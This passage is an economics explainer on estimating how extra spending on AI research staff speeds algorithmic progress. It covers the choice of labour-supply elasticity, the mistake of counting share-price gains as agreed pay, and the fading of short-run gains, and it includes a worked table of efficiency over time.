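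None of these figures applies when every employer in a field expands, because firms cannot all grow by hiring from each other. Lehr assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for the whole economy, taken from research on workers in general. In a field that needs only people, using the average firm's elasticity instead of 0.5 would raise the estimated gain in discovery from 12 to 27 per cent.

### Treating share gains as agreed pay

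Suppose a researcher expects to earn $500,000 next year, including $75,000 in shares, and the employer fixes the number of shares in advance. If the share price then rises by a third, the researcher receives $525,000 without a raise. Lehr includes this kind of pay in the growth model because otherwise a rising share price can make it look as if the firm had to pay more to attract staff.

Shares made up about 12 per cent of American research workers' pay in the 2019 survey that Lehr cites, but about two thirds at OpenAI's British arm in 2025. The error can therefore be much larger in AI. Suppose a lab doubles its research staff by offering 20 per cent more pay, which implies an elasticity of 3.8. If two thirds of pay is in shares and the share price triples, existing staff receive 2.3 times what they expected. Someone who mistakes that increase for the pay rise needed to double the staff would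 calculate an elasticity of only 0.8.

Ignoring share gains altogether is also a mistake, since the prospect of them attracts some recruits.

### Reading a short-run figure as permanent

The supply of researchers becomes more elastic over time as people train and change careers. In a field that needs only people, doubling the payroll would increase discovery by an estimated 12 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after ten. A funder who needs results next year should use the first figure.

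The faster pace fades because the field uses up its easier ideas sooner. Suppose algorithmic efficiency would have tripled every year without the extra money, and λ and β are both 0.75. In the main case, research effort jumps to 74 per cent above its previous path and stays that far above it.

| Time since the budget doubled | Extra speed of progress | Extra efficiency so far |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 52% | 0% |
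| One year | 18% | 40% |
| Three years | 3% | 67% |
| Long run | 0% | 74% |

After three years, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If progress had stayed 52 per cent faster, they would be 5.5 times as efficient.
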